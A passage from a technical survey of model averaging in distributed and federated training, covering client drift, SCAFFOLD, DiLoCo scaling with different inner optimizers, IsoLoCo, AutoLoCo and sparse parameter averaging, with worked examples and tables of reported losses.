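If both workers train until they converge and then average, they get x = 5. The joint loss there is 31.25, compared with 20 at its minimum. Worker 2's model has a joint loss of 25 before averaging, so the average is worse than worker 2's model alone.

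Shorter rounds reduce the error. In H gradient steps with learning rate η, a worker whose loss has curvature c covers a fraction p = 1 − (1 − ηc)ᴴ of the distance to its own minimum. If the workers average after every H steps and repeat this many times, x settles where their two pulls balance, p₁(10 − x) = p₂x, which gives

x = 10p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

For η = 0.1, the resting points are as follows.

| Inner steps H | p₁ | p₂ | Resting point | Joint loss above its minimum |
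|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 3.07 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 4.80 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.99 | 11.15 |
| Until convergence | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 11.25 |

With H = 1 this is data-parallel training, and the answer is exact. In longer rounds, worker 2 reaches its minimum early and stops while worker 1 keeps moving, so worker 1 gets more influence than it should. A smaller learning rate also helps: with η = 0.01, rounds of ten steps settle at 2.22. But both remedies require more communication. Each round removes 82% of the remaining distance to the resting point when H = 10, but 25% when H = 1. An outer optimizer with momentum does not correct the error, because the averaged pseudo-gradient is zero at the resting point.

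If the two losses had the same curvature, p₁ and p₂ would be equal for every H, and x would settle at the joint minimum, halfway between the two workers' minima. The error in this example therefore arises only because the losses differ in both curvature and the location of their minima.

Unlike data can cause three different failures, and each needs its own test:

- **A barrier:** the average has a higher joint loss than the workers have on average. The example has no barrier, since the workers' mean joint loss at their own minima is 62.5, twice the loss of their average.
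- **A displaced average:** the average lies in the right basin but away from the joint minimum, like x = 5 in the example. To detect this, one has to compare the average with a model trained on all the data together.
- **Lost specialization:** the average does worse on a worker's own data than that worker did. In the example this happens even at the joint minimum, where worker 1's own loss is 32 instead of 0. One weight cannot be both 10 and 0, although a large network may have room for both skills.

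### Client drift and its correction

Researchers in federated learning call their workers clients, and they call the pull toward separate minima client drift. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, worked out how much it can slow FedAvg. They describe how unlike the data are with two measures. The first is gradient dissimilarity, the smallest G and B for which

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖² at every θ.

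At the joint minimum ∇L is zero, so G² must be at least the workers' mean squared gradient there. In the example, the gradients at x = 2 are −8 and 8, so G is at least 8. The other measure, δ, limits how much the curvature of any worker's loss can differ from that of the joint loss, and is 1.5 in the example.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there are strongly convex losses (losses whose curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere) for which FedAvg with two or more inner steps has an error of order G²/(μR²) after R rounds. This holds even if the gradients have no noise and every worker takes part in every round. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many rounds, while ordinary gradient descent cuts it by a constant factor in each round. FedAvg is slow here because it needs small learning rates to converge near the true minimum.

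Their remedy, SCAFFOLD, gives each worker a correction term cᵢ, which estimates the worker's own gradient. The server keeps c, the average of these estimates, and each inner step becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(gᵢ − cᵢ + c).

Subtracting cᵢ removes the pull of the worker's own data, and adding c replaces it with the average pull across all workers. At x = 2 in the example, c₁ = −8, c₂ = 8 and c = 0, so both corrected gradients are zero and x = 2 is now a fixed point for any H. However, each worker must store its cᵢ between rounds and exchange twice as much data.

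SCAFFOLD converges at least as fast as SGD with a batch H times larger, however different the workers' data are. For quadratic losses, Karimireddy and colleagues also derived that roughly β/δ local steps are worth taking, where β is the largest curvature. In the example this gives 4/1.5, or about three steps. The formula does not depend on G, so similar curvature makes local steps useful even when the workers' minima are far apart.

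They tested both methods on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, which they split among 100 workers. Part of each worker's data was random and the rest came from a list sorted by label. In every round, 20 of the workers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

| Method | Inner steps | Sorted data | 10% random | All random |
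|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 25 | 428 | 34 | 10 |
| FedAvg | 100 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 25 | 152 | 20 | 10 |
| SCAFFOLD | 100 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

On sorted data, longer rounds made FedAvg slower than SGD, but they helped it when just 10% of the data was assigned to workers at random. The loss was convex, so it had no barriers, and the slowdown on sorted data can be attributed to drift.

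In a preliminary test on a two-layer neural network with sorted data, FedAvg reached 78.7% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, compared with 76.6% for SGD and 80.1% for SCAFFOLD. FedAvg may have beaten SGD because it computed more gradients per round. These scores are for the shared model only, so they can't distinguish a loss barrier between the workers' models from a displaced average.

### When different data do little harm

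On many realistic federated datasets, FedAvg works about as well as SCAFFOLD, which worst-case theory does not predict. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that gradient dissimilarity is the wrong measure. It measures how far each worker's gradient deviates from the average gradient, but the quality of the averaged model depends on the workers' combined update after H local steps, in which opposite deviations may cancel.

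"On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data" proposes a different measure, the average drift at optimum, ρ. Every worker starts at the joint minimum and takes H gradient steps without noise, and ρ is the length of their average pseudo-gradient divided by ηH. In the example with η = 0.1 and H = 10, worker 1 moves up by 5.21 and worker 2 moves down by 1.99, so their average moves up by 1.61. Since ηH = 1, ρ is also 1.61. If the curvatures were equal, ρ would be zero however far apart the minima were.

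Wang and colleagues construct a case where G can be arbitrarily large and yet ρ vanishes. The workers fit linear regressions to data with the same true weights but different kinds of input, and each has only a few noisy examples. The noise shifts each worker's minimum by a different amount. Because the noise is independent of the inputs, which determine the curvature, the effects of these shifts cancel over many workers. With n examples per worker, ρ is of order 1/√(nk), while the gradient dissimilarity is of order 1/√n. As the number of workers grows, FedAvg converges to the true weights exponentially fast, and with a suitable learning rate more inner steps speed it up.

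Their general theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses. For noiseless local steps, the squared distance from the joint minimum after R rounds is at most of order

exp(−R × min(κ, H) / 16κ) + ρ²,

where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second is the remaining cost of unlike data. If ρ is zero, FedAvg has the same convergence rate as with random data. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues, which describes the worst case. Both analyses suggest that large differences between the workers' gradients need not matter if their losses curve alike.

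Wang and colleagues measured ρ on two realistic datasets, one of handwritten characters and one of posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the task was to predict the next word. They first trained a model with ordinary SGD to approximate the joint optimum. When workers started from that model, ρ² stayed near zero as H increased, while the bound that earlier theory used in its place kept growing. At rounds 50 and 100 of a FedAvg run on the handwriting data, the earlier bound was about ten times the quantity it was meant to bound. These measurements test whether the average is displaced, not whether barriers separate the workers' models, and they come from neural networks, although the theory assumes convexity.

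The regression workers all have the same correct output for any given input and differ only in which inputs they train on. Clustered web text may be similar, since the best prediction for the next word depends mostly on the passage and much less on which worker trains on it. This could be why DiLoCo reached nearly the same perplexity on clustered and random text, though nobody seems to have measured ρ there. Consistent labels aren't always enough, however. A worker with only images of the digit 3 has labels consistent with the other workers' labels, but it can still lower its own loss by predicting "3" for every image. Sorting the data by label creates this situation, and FedAvg did worst in that condition.

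### Averaging one layer at a time

Drift affects some layers more than others. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) compared the layers of VGG-11 networks that workers had trained with FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The workers' models differed most in the deeper layers, especially the last layer, the classifier, which chooses among the classes. The loss barrier might arise there too.

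In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without synchronizing them. Some pairs saw all the data, in different orders or from different starting weights. Others acted as federated workers with separate data. For splits with different class mixes, a Dirichlet distribution determined each worker's proportions. Its parameter α controls the skew. At α = 12 the two workers had similar mixes, while at α = 0.1 most of each worker's images came from a few classes.

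At intervals during training, they averaged either the whole network or a single layer, keeping the other layers from one of the two models. Averaging the whole network always produced a loss barrier, but averaging any single layer did not. When they averaged larger and larger groups of layers, starting from either end of the network, the barrier appeared once the group included the middle layers. The same layers were responsible whether the workers' data was split randomly or was unlike. The layers that differ most between workers are therefore not necessarily the ones that spoil the average.

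Adilova and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a network of linear layers, the output is a linear function of any one layer's weights when the others stay fixed, so the squared error is convex in that layer's weights. When two layers change together, their changes multiply, and the error may no longer be convex.

Convexity alone doesn't guarantee a low loss, though. Their smallest example is a network with two weights and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The models (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Averaging only the second weight turns the first model into (2, 1.25), with a loss of 2.25, while averaging both weights gives (1.25, 1.25), with a loss of 0.32. Averaging one layer is worse here because it moves the first model toward (2, 2), a hybrid that neither worker trained.

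Barriers appeared in these experiments, but they also appeared with random data, so differences in the data did not create them. The networks also never synchronized, unlike DiLoCo's workers.

In a separate experiment, Adilova and colleagues tested each federated worker on data distributed like its own training data. With mild skew (α = 3), mean accuracy was 61.8% when workers averaged the full model and 50.3% when each trained alone. With extreme skew (α = 0.01), it was 24.2% with full averaging and 91.8% with training alone. Averaging only some of the layers gave between 92% and 95%, regardless of which layers were averaged.

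This test detects lost specialization but exaggerates it. A worker whose images nearly all belong to one class can score over 90% by almost always predicting that class, while the shared model has to tell ten classes apart. Still, 24% accuracy on ten classes is poor, which suggests that the shared model had also failed to learn the joint task.

### One merge at the end of training

Zhu and colleagues also tested averaging all the models once after training under strong skew. During training, their workers averaged only occasionally and in random pairs. In the main experiment, 32 workers trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each worker had 4,096 images, with the classes split at α = 0.1. Training lasted 300 rounds of 100 steps, and each worker averaged with a partner about 60 times.

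Just before that merge, the workers were about as inaccurate on the full set of classes as workers that had never communicated. The merged model came close to the accuracy of federated training, in which all workers average after every round. By Zhu and colleagues' formulas, producing it took about a tenth as much traffic as federated training. The pattern held for both a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. It also held on CIFAR-100 and with milder skew.

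In most of these experiments the workers started from different weights, so the usual argument gives no reason to expect a good average. Averaging failed when the workers never communicated, so the occasional averaging between pairs presumably brought their hidden units into a common arrangement, although Zhu and colleagues did not track this. A shared start is therefore not the only way to make networks compatible.

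They also tried concentrating full averaging in one short window of the run, and late windows gave the best final accuracy. Their theory may explain this. The merged model can converge as fast as data-parallel SGD as long as the workers' spread is small relative to the gradient at their average. This gradient shrinks late in training, so the spread must be smaller then. The proof assumes SGD, a common starting point, a fairly high learning rate and a loss that becomes more sharply curved as training lowers it.

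The advice seems to conflict with He and colleagues' work on language models, where workers could go longer between synchronizations later in training. This may be because workers with randomly divided data drift apart from noise, which matters less as the learning rate falls, while workers with different kinds of data have separate minima that keep pulling them apart.

The merged model outperformed its own workers, which is evidence that there was no loss barrier at their average, though the workers were weak and easy to beat. It also came close to federated training, which suggests that merging only once moved the model little further from the joint minimum. But federated training can itself settle away from that minimum, and detecting this would require a comparison with a network trained on all the images together.

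### Splitting the data to separate conflicts

Starting from a pretrained model should make differences in the workers' data easier to handle. In *Local Superior Soups*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues attribute poor federated averages to workers getting trapped in isolated low-loss valleys, which would mean there is a loss barrier between them. They derive a limit on how many inner steps are useful, which falls as the workers' gradients become less alike. Pretraining makes the gradients more alike and usually puts the workers closer to a good solution. However, the derivation assumes convex losses, which cannot have separate valleys, so it supports the benefit of pretraining better than the claim that workers get trapped.

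Federated workers have to train on the data they are given, but a developer who holds all the data can choose how to split it. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) assign conflicting datasets to different workers. Their method, MERIT, is for instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model on examples of requests and good answers.

1. Compute the model's average gradient on a small sample from each dataset.
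2. Compare the directions of these gradients and find the main axes along which the datasets disagree.
3. Split the datasets in half along each axis, which gives 2, 4 or 8 groups of similar size.
4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each group, with no communication between copies.
5. Average the copies once, weighting each by the number of tokens in its group.

Choi and Kim applied this to a vision-language model with 3 billion weights and 136 tasks. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

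| Training method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.7 |
| Joint training, 1 epoch | 54.3 |
| Random split, 8 groups, one merge | 54.5 |
| Average of 2 models, each trained on all the data | 55.4 |
| MERIT, 2 groups | 55.2 |
| MERIT, 4 groups | 55.7 |
| MERIT, 8 groups | 57.0 |

Two benchmarks account for about four fifths of the lead that MERIT with 8 groups has over joint training. One tests reading text in images, and the other tests open-ended answers. On the second, joint training cut the starting model's score from 53.2 to 41.9, mostly by making its answers short and generic, while MERIT scored 52.0. Much of MERIT's lead therefore came from preserving an ability the model already had.

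Choi and Kim justify the split with the quadratic identity for the gain from averaging, in which more disagreement in steep directions means a larger gain. But this gain is measured against the workers' mean loss, so a split can increase it by making the workers worse. They approximate each worker's movement as one step along its group's mean gradient. With equal groups, averaging these steps gives one step along the overall mean gradient, however the developer divides the datasets. Under this approximation, every balanced split produces the same merged model, so the theory does not explain why MERIT beat random splitting.

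Their diagnostics distinguish unusually clearly between a loss barrier and a displaced average. With four groups, they measured the loss at 21 points along each of ten lines, six between pairs of workers and four from a worker to the merged model, and found no barrier on any of them. The merged model's loss in this test was 1.97, below the workers' mean of 2.20 and just below the best worker's 1.99. Yet after one epoch, the merged model's training loss on the full mixture was 1.17, compared with 0.56 for joint training. After six epochs, the losses were 1.33 and 0.06.

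The workers shared a basin, but their average was far from the joint minimum, and the distance grew the longer they trained apart. The differences in data may not be the only cause, because each worker also saw only a quarter of the examples and so probably took fewer steps. The merged model still scored better on the benchmarks than the jointly trained one. Choi and Kim attribute this to regularization, since averaging kept the merged model closer to the starting weights.

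MERIT's advantage was smaller at larger scale and on text-only tasks. With 7-billion-weight models trained on 1.6 million examples, MERIT with four groups beat joint training by about half a point from either of two starting models (55.4 against 54.9, and 61.5 against 60.9). Starting from the stronger model, it preserved open-ended answering much better than joint training but scored lower on a mathematics benchmark (43.0 against 49.7). On 66 text-only tasks, MERIT scored 58.4 and a random split into four groups scored 58.3.

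The mathematics result could be a case of lost specialization. Checking this would require scoring each worker on its own tasks before and after the merge.

Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, address lost specialization directly. They fine-tuned copies of a language model with 3 billion weights, each on its own task, and compared merging once at the end with merging repeatedly during training, using the same number of local updates. They did this with four published merging rules. Repeated merging lowered the mean loss over all the tasks every time:

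| Merging rule | Loss, one merge | Loss, repeated merges | Performance score, one merge | Performance score, repeated merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 2.97 | 2.00 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| DARE | 1.93 | 1.67 | 0.807 | 0.914 |
| TIES | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.883 | 0.938 |
| ConsensusTA | 1.83 | 1.49 | 0.942 | 0.945 |

Task Arithmetic, which adds up the copies' weight changes and scales the sum, is the closest of the four rules to plain averaging and benefited most from shorter rounds. The other three discard or mask part of each copy's changes to reduce interference between tasks, which may be why they benefited less.

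## More workers, longer gaps and adaptive optimizers

Repeated averaging also reduces model quality when every worker draws from the same data. Douillard and colleagues' tests partly hid this effect, because each worker kept its full batch and so more workers processed more text. With a fixed token budget, adding workers shrinks each worker's batch, so each of eight workers computes its gradients from an eighth of the examples that a data-parallel run uses at each step.

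### The cost of splitting a fixed token budget

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues measured this cost on language models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. They trained from random weights on 20 tokens per weight, with H = 30, and tuned the batch size and the learning rates for each number of workers. These are some of the final losses:

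| Weights | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |

With eight workers, the loss was 3.9% above data-parallel training for the smallest model and 1.1% above it for the largest. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to the data-parallel losses, in which loss falls as the number of weights to the power −0.095. By that curve, a 3.9% higher loss is equivalent to training a model a third smaller on a third less text, and a 1.1% higher loss is equivalent to a model about a tenth smaller.

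Training with one worker beat data-parallel training at every model size because of the outer optimizer, so comparing one worker with eight shows more clearly how much splitting the batch hurts. The difference was 0.139 for the smallest model and 0.034 for the largest.

They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion weights, using settings predicted from the smaller runs. Two workers beat data-parallel training by 0.004 at both sizes. Four workers did worse than it by 0.006 at both sizes, the same gap as at 2.4 billion weights, so the benefit of size may have levelled off. The predicted settings may also have been slightly wrong.

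Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, ran a similar study on models with 150 million to 3.1 billion weights. With 16 workers, the gap to data-parallel training shrank steadily as the models grew, but with fewer workers it did not always do so. They suspect that differences in tuning, data or learning-rate schedule explain this.

It is uncertain why larger models lose less, but batch size may be one reason. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size grew roughly with the square root of model size, so it was about seven times as large at 2.4 billion weights as at 35 million. The larger batches may have made each worker's gradients less noisy.

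The same study varied H from 1 to 300 and retuned only the outer learning rate. H = 1 gave the worst loss at every model size, even though workers that synchronize after every step have no time to drift apart. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models and for a single worker. A single worker has no others to drift away from, so the part of the increase that also occurs with one worker must come from the outer optimizer acting less often.

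The best outer learning rate also rose with H and the number of workers. If longer rounds had regularly put the average on a ridge, smaller outer steps might have worked better. The higher rate for more workers agrees with Agarwala's correction for noise in linear regression.

Image classifiers had similar trouble in the 2021 ImageNet study by Ortiz and colleagues, where even eight-step rounds lost accuracy with many workers. *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) also used H = 8 on ImageNet, but built up to it with one, two and four local steps per round in the first three epochs. Short early rounds fit the basin explanation, since copies of an image classifier made early in training were the ones that ended up in different basins. They would also help if the early problem were noise.

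### Lost progress without a loss barrier

Averaging the workers' steps can lose progress even when no ridge separates the workers, as in the earlier example with gradients of 3 and −1. It loses more when a fixed batch is split among more workers. Suppose the optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient, and the full batch's gradient for one weight has a mean equal to its standard deviation. The sign is then right 84% of the time, so a data-parallel step makes 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of a full step's progress on average. With 64 workers, each worker's gradient has eight times the standard deviation, so its sign is right only 55% of the time and the workers' average step makes 0.10 of a full step's progress.

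Multiplying the learning rate by eight raises this to 0.80, roughly the data-parallel value. But it also increases the noise, giving the averaged step a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.73 for data-parallel training. This calculation does not depend on the shape of the loss.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested how much of the drop in performance appears before workers can drift apart. They trained a language model with 178 million weights, averaging the workers' weights after every step without outer momentum. Each worker kept its own optimizer state. For comparison, they also trained with H = 30 and outer Nesterov momentum.

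The inner optimizers included Muon, SOAP and SPlus as well as AdamW. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes all of its singular values equal, so that no direction dominates. SOAP uses statistics of past gradients to rotate the update into new axes, rescales each entry as Adam does, and rotates it back. SPlus uses the same rotation but keeps only the sign of each entry.

| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel | 8 workers, H = 1 | 8 workers, H = 30 | 64 workers, H = 1 | 64 workers, H = 30 |
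|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.880 | 2.932 | 2.952 | 3.157 | 3.208 |
| Muon | 2.858 | 2.979 | 2.887 | 3.417 | 3.099 |
| SOAP | 2.816 | 2.842 | 2.851 | 2.958 | 2.951 |
| SPlus | 2.853 | 2.837 | 2.851 | 2.912 | 2.942 |

With AdamW and 64 workers, the loss was 0.277 above data-parallel training when workers synchronized after every step (H = 1) and 0.328 above it when they synchronized every 30 steps (H = 30). Most of the gap was therefore already present at H = 1. The comparison isn't exact because the outer optimizers differed, but a ridge in the loss between workers seems unlikely to cause most of the gap when they are only one step apart.

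### Mean mismatch and stochastic error

Belilovsky and colleagues divide the error of an averaged update into two parts. Let Δ be the average pseudo-gradient, μ its expected value, and d the expected movement of data-parallel training over the same H steps with the same inner optimizer. Let α be a number that rescales Δ, as a higher learning rate would. In any direction q, the expected squared error is

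(α q·μ − q·d)² + α² × variance of q·Δ.

The first term is the mean mismatch, the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many repetitions of the round. In the example with 64 workers, it is the gap between 0.10 and 0.68 before rescaling, and between 0.80 and 0.68 afterwards. The second term is the stochastic error, which comes from the random choice of training examples.

They measured both terms in the 178-million-weight model, along the noisiest direction of each weight matrix. The mean mismatch averaged 19% of the stochastic error for AdamW, 14% for Muon and about 8% for SOAP and SPlus, so the stochastic error was the larger problem in those directions. Relative to the size of the data-parallel update, the stochastic error was at least 13 times as large for AdamW as for any other optimizer.

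Choosing the noisiest directions favours the second term, though. The mismatch could matter more in quieter directions, where much of the useful progress may happen. The measure also compares each update with the data-parallel mean, but a real data-parallel update is noisy too, so a nonzero stochastic error doesn't by itself make local training worse.

The distribution of the noise matters as well as its total. If a total variance of 10 is spread evenly over ten directions, each has a variance of 1. If nine of them have 0.1 each, the tenth has 9.1. Scatter raises the loss more in steep directions, so the uneven case is much worse when the noisy direction is also steep.

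AdamW came close to this bad case. With 64 workers, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as much along AdamW's noisiest direction as along random directions. The ratio was 47 to 100 for Muon, about 5 for SOAP and 1.5 for SPlus. With eight workers, AdamW's ratio was 86 to 170. Averaging can reduce quality this way even when the workers share a basin, because their average can land off the valley floor in a steep direction with no ridge between them.

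The final losses at H = 30 followed the same order. These are the results for a model with 512 million weights, trained on 10.25 billion tokens:

| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel | 8 workers | 32 workers | 64 workers | 96 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.881 | 2.958 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.738 | 2.787 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.649 | 2.676 |
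| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.646 | 2.663 |

Going from data-parallel training to 96 workers raised the loss by about 12% for AdamW, 8% for Muon, 4% for SOAP and 2% for SPlus. SPlus had the highest data-parallel loss of the three newer optimizers but the lowest loss with 64 or more workers.

This account fits the runs with H = 1 less well. After a single step, Muon's noise was far more even across directions than AdamW's, yet Muon did worse than AdamW when the workers averaged after every step. Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that the outer optimizer, which differed between the two sets of runs, may work better with some inner optimizers than with others.

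Raising AdamW's β₂ parameter fixes part of its trouble. AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Smaller batches make this estimate noisier, and a higher β₂ compensates by averaging it over more steps. If β₂ is 0.99 with eight workers, the rule that Belilovsky and colleagues adopt sets it to about 0.9987 with 64, so the estimate averages over eight times as many steps but the same number of examples. Changing only β₂ lowered the 512-million-weight model's loss with 64 workers from 2.884 to 2.849.

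### Muon as the inner optimizer

Thérien and colleagues had already found that DiLoCo scales better with Muon inside each worker, a combination they call MuLoCo. They compared each method with data-parallel training using the same inner optimizer, so that Muon's general advantage over AdamW would not skew the comparison. With one or two workers, both methods beat their data-parallel baselines. With more than two, MuLoCo lost less performance relative to its baseline than DiLoCo did. With eight workers, this advantage stayed about the same for rounds of 15 to 240 steps.

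To find out why, they took checkpoints from data-parallel runs of a 416-million-weight model and continued each one for 30 steps, using 1 to 16 workers and the same total batch size. They then measured the cosine similarity between each averaged pseudo-gradient and the single worker's. Similarity fell as workers were added, but Muon's stayed higher throughout and fell more slowly.

AdamW's steps also varied in length from worker to worker, so a few long steps could dominate an average. Muon's steps had nearly equal lengths because each step's singular values are equal, which fixes its length.

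Averaging also weakened AdamW's strongest directions more than Muon's. Suppose two workers make updates of strength 1 in unrelated directions, such as the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). Their average is diag(½, ½), whose largest singular value is half that of either update. If both updates were diag(1, 0), their average would be too, and nothing would be weakened. Thérien and colleagues call this weakening interference, and found that it grew with the number of workers for AdamW but shrank for Muon. They say their measurements do not prove that interference causes the worse training.

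They also trained models with 15 billion weights, using settings extrapolated from the smaller runs. With 16 workers, MuLoCo nearly matched its single-worker result and equalled data-parallel AdamW on language benchmarks. AdamW is an easier baseline to match than data-parallel Muon, which generally did better in the smaller runs.

None of these measurements is a test for barriers, because the directions of the workers' updates do not reveal whether a ridge separates them.

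### Evening out the averaged update

Since DiLoCo with outer SGD is a repeated model merge, Horoi and colleagues tried five published merging methods in place of the plain average of the workers' updates. They trained a 178-million-weight model with eight workers. Iso-C did best, with a loss of 2.929 compared with 2.990 for plain averaging. TIES and DARE, which discard part of each worker's update, did slightly worse than plain averaging, and the more they discarded, the worse they did. TSV-M, which is based on singular values, did much worse.

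Iso-C first averages the pseudo-gradients, then computes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the average for each weight matrix. U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds their strengths, the singular values. Iso-C replaces all the singular values with their mean σ̄, which gives σ̄UVᵀ. For example, singular values of 9 and 1 both become 5. Horoi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum to this step and named the result IsoLoCo.

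They trained with up to 128 workers at H = 30 and kept the total batch at 256 sequences, so with 128 workers each had only two sequences per step. Data-parallel AdamW reached 2.881.

| Method | 4 workers | 32 workers | 128 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, outer SGD | 2.937 | 3.178 | 3.601 |
| DiLoCo, outer Nesterov momentum | 2.911 | 3.077 | 3.355 |
| Iso-C without momentum | 2.891 | 3.070 | 3.280 |
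| IsoLoCo | 2.864 | 2.992 | 3.160 |

IsoLoCo beat data-parallel training with up to four workers. At 128 workers it was 9.7% worse than data-parallel training, while DiLoCo was 16.5% worse. IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo grew from 0.027 with one worker to 0.195 with 128. Some of the gain comes from a better outer step, since with one worker there is nothing to merge, but the growth of the lead suggests that IsoLoCo also repairs damage from averaging.

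Horoi and colleagues tested which singular values mattered by changing only some of them in runs with eight workers. Lowering only the large ones to the mean gave a loss of 2.894, close to the full method's 2.889. Raising only the small ones gave 2.931, which is closer to DiLoCo's 2.950. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting a few dominant directions. This fits the finding that AdamW's noise concentrates in steep directions, although Horoi and colleagues did not measure the curvature along the directions they limited.

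IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo shrank with longer rounds, from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.017 at H = 240. If the method's main benefit were to repair the effects of workers drifting apart, we might expect the lead to grow with H.

The success of IsoLoCo also limits what the common-basin argument can explain. The argument concerns the loss at the workers' average, but IsoLoCo starts the next round from a different point. For example, changing strengths of 9 and 1 to 5 and 5 moves the shared model off the line from its old position to the average. Training still improved, even without momentum, so the exact average was again not the best place to continue from.

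Muon and IsoLoCo both even out singular values, at different points in the round, so their benefits overlap. With eight workers, IsoLoCo, MuLoCo and the combination of the two were within about 0.7% of one another. From 32 workers upward the combination was best, and at 128 it beat MuLoCo by 1.6%. Belilovsky and colleagues later found that, with a well-tuned β₂, IsoLoCo with AdamW could beat MuLoCo at high worker counts. It also needs less computation, since it processes the matrices once per round instead of at every step.

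### Changing the length of rounds

AutoLoCo, by He and colleagues, adapts the length of rounds during training. In an experiment with four workers, DiLoCo synchronized 100 times and reached a training loss of 2.8251. Adapting only the round length reduced the number of synchronizations to 73 but gave a slightly higher loss of 2.8310. The full method also adjusts the outer optimizer to the length of each round, which lowered the loss to 2.8116 with the same 73 synchronizations.

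The adjustment depends on ρ, the sum of the inner learning rates over the chosen round divided by the same sum over a standard round. The outer momentum becomes 0.9 to the power ρ, because past pseudo-gradients should decay more over a longer round. For a round of 750 steps instead of 500 at a constant learning rate, ρ is 1.5, the momentum falls to 0.854, and the outer learning rate rises to 2.2 times its usual value. Together, these changes make each pseudo-gradient's total effect on the weights 1.5 times as large as usual, apart from limits that He and colleagues place on the settings. Lowering the momentum without raising the outer learning rate worsened the loss to 2.8484.

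So the adaptive rounds saved communication, and the better loss came from the outer optimizer. The method also worked for fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion weights. With eight workers, it synchronized 49 times, compared with 65 for DiLoCo. Its loss on test conversations was 0.877, compared with 0.911 for DiLoCo and 0.875 for data-parallel training.

AutoLoCo's drift and coherence signals can indicate that workers are spreading out unusually fast, but they contain no information about the loss between the workers, so they do not measure whether the workers share a basin.

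### Sharing a few weights at every step

In SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging), workers exchange a small random fraction of their weights at each step and average only those. Beton, Reed and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training Using Sparse Parameter Averaging*, state that this keeps the models "within the same basin". They report that adding it to DiLoCo allows rounds 100 times as long, with no extra training time and some gain in performance.

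The reset argument for DiLoCo can be adapted to this method. Suppose the workers all average the same random 0.5% of the weights at each step. Each weight is then averaged about once every 200 steps, which takes as much traffic as averaging the whole model every 200 steps. If each step adds S to the workers' mean squared distance from their average and the exchange leaves 99.5% of the total, the squared distance settles at S / (1 − 0.995) = 200S. With full averaging every 200 steps, it grows to 200S before each synchronization resets it to zero. Sparse sharing therefore limits the distance to the same maximum, but the workers never all hold the same weights.

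That argument relies on distance, but in experiments on copied networks, distance was a poor guide to whether models average well. *SPARTA*, a blog post by EXO Labs, the company behind the method, describes tests on a language model with 124 million weights and two to eight workers. Separation was measured mainly by the correlation between the workers' weights, which reached 0.9 after about 1,000 steps when workers exchanged 0.5% of the weights per step. That rise suggests that the workers did not start from identical weights. If so, the exchanges produced the shared arrangement of hidden units, much as they seem to have done in Zhu and colleagues' image experiments.

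The post also gives the perplexity of the average of all the workers' models, an average the method never computes during training. With two workers, this average was comparable to a model from fully synchronized training. Its loss rose when the workers shared too little. When they exchanged 0.5% of their weights only once every 20 steps, so that each weight was averaged about once in 4,000 steps, quality fell slightly. Training became unstable at much longer intervals.

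This is closer to a basin test than anything in AutoLoCo, because the average is a point between the workers. But EXO Labs did not compare the average's loss with the workers' losses at the same step. A high loss for the average could mean that a ridge had formed between good workers, or that the workers themselves were training badly. Recording both losses would distinguish these cases, and testing unequally weighted averages would show whether the low-loss region extends beyond the centre of the group.

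## Evidence from large training runs

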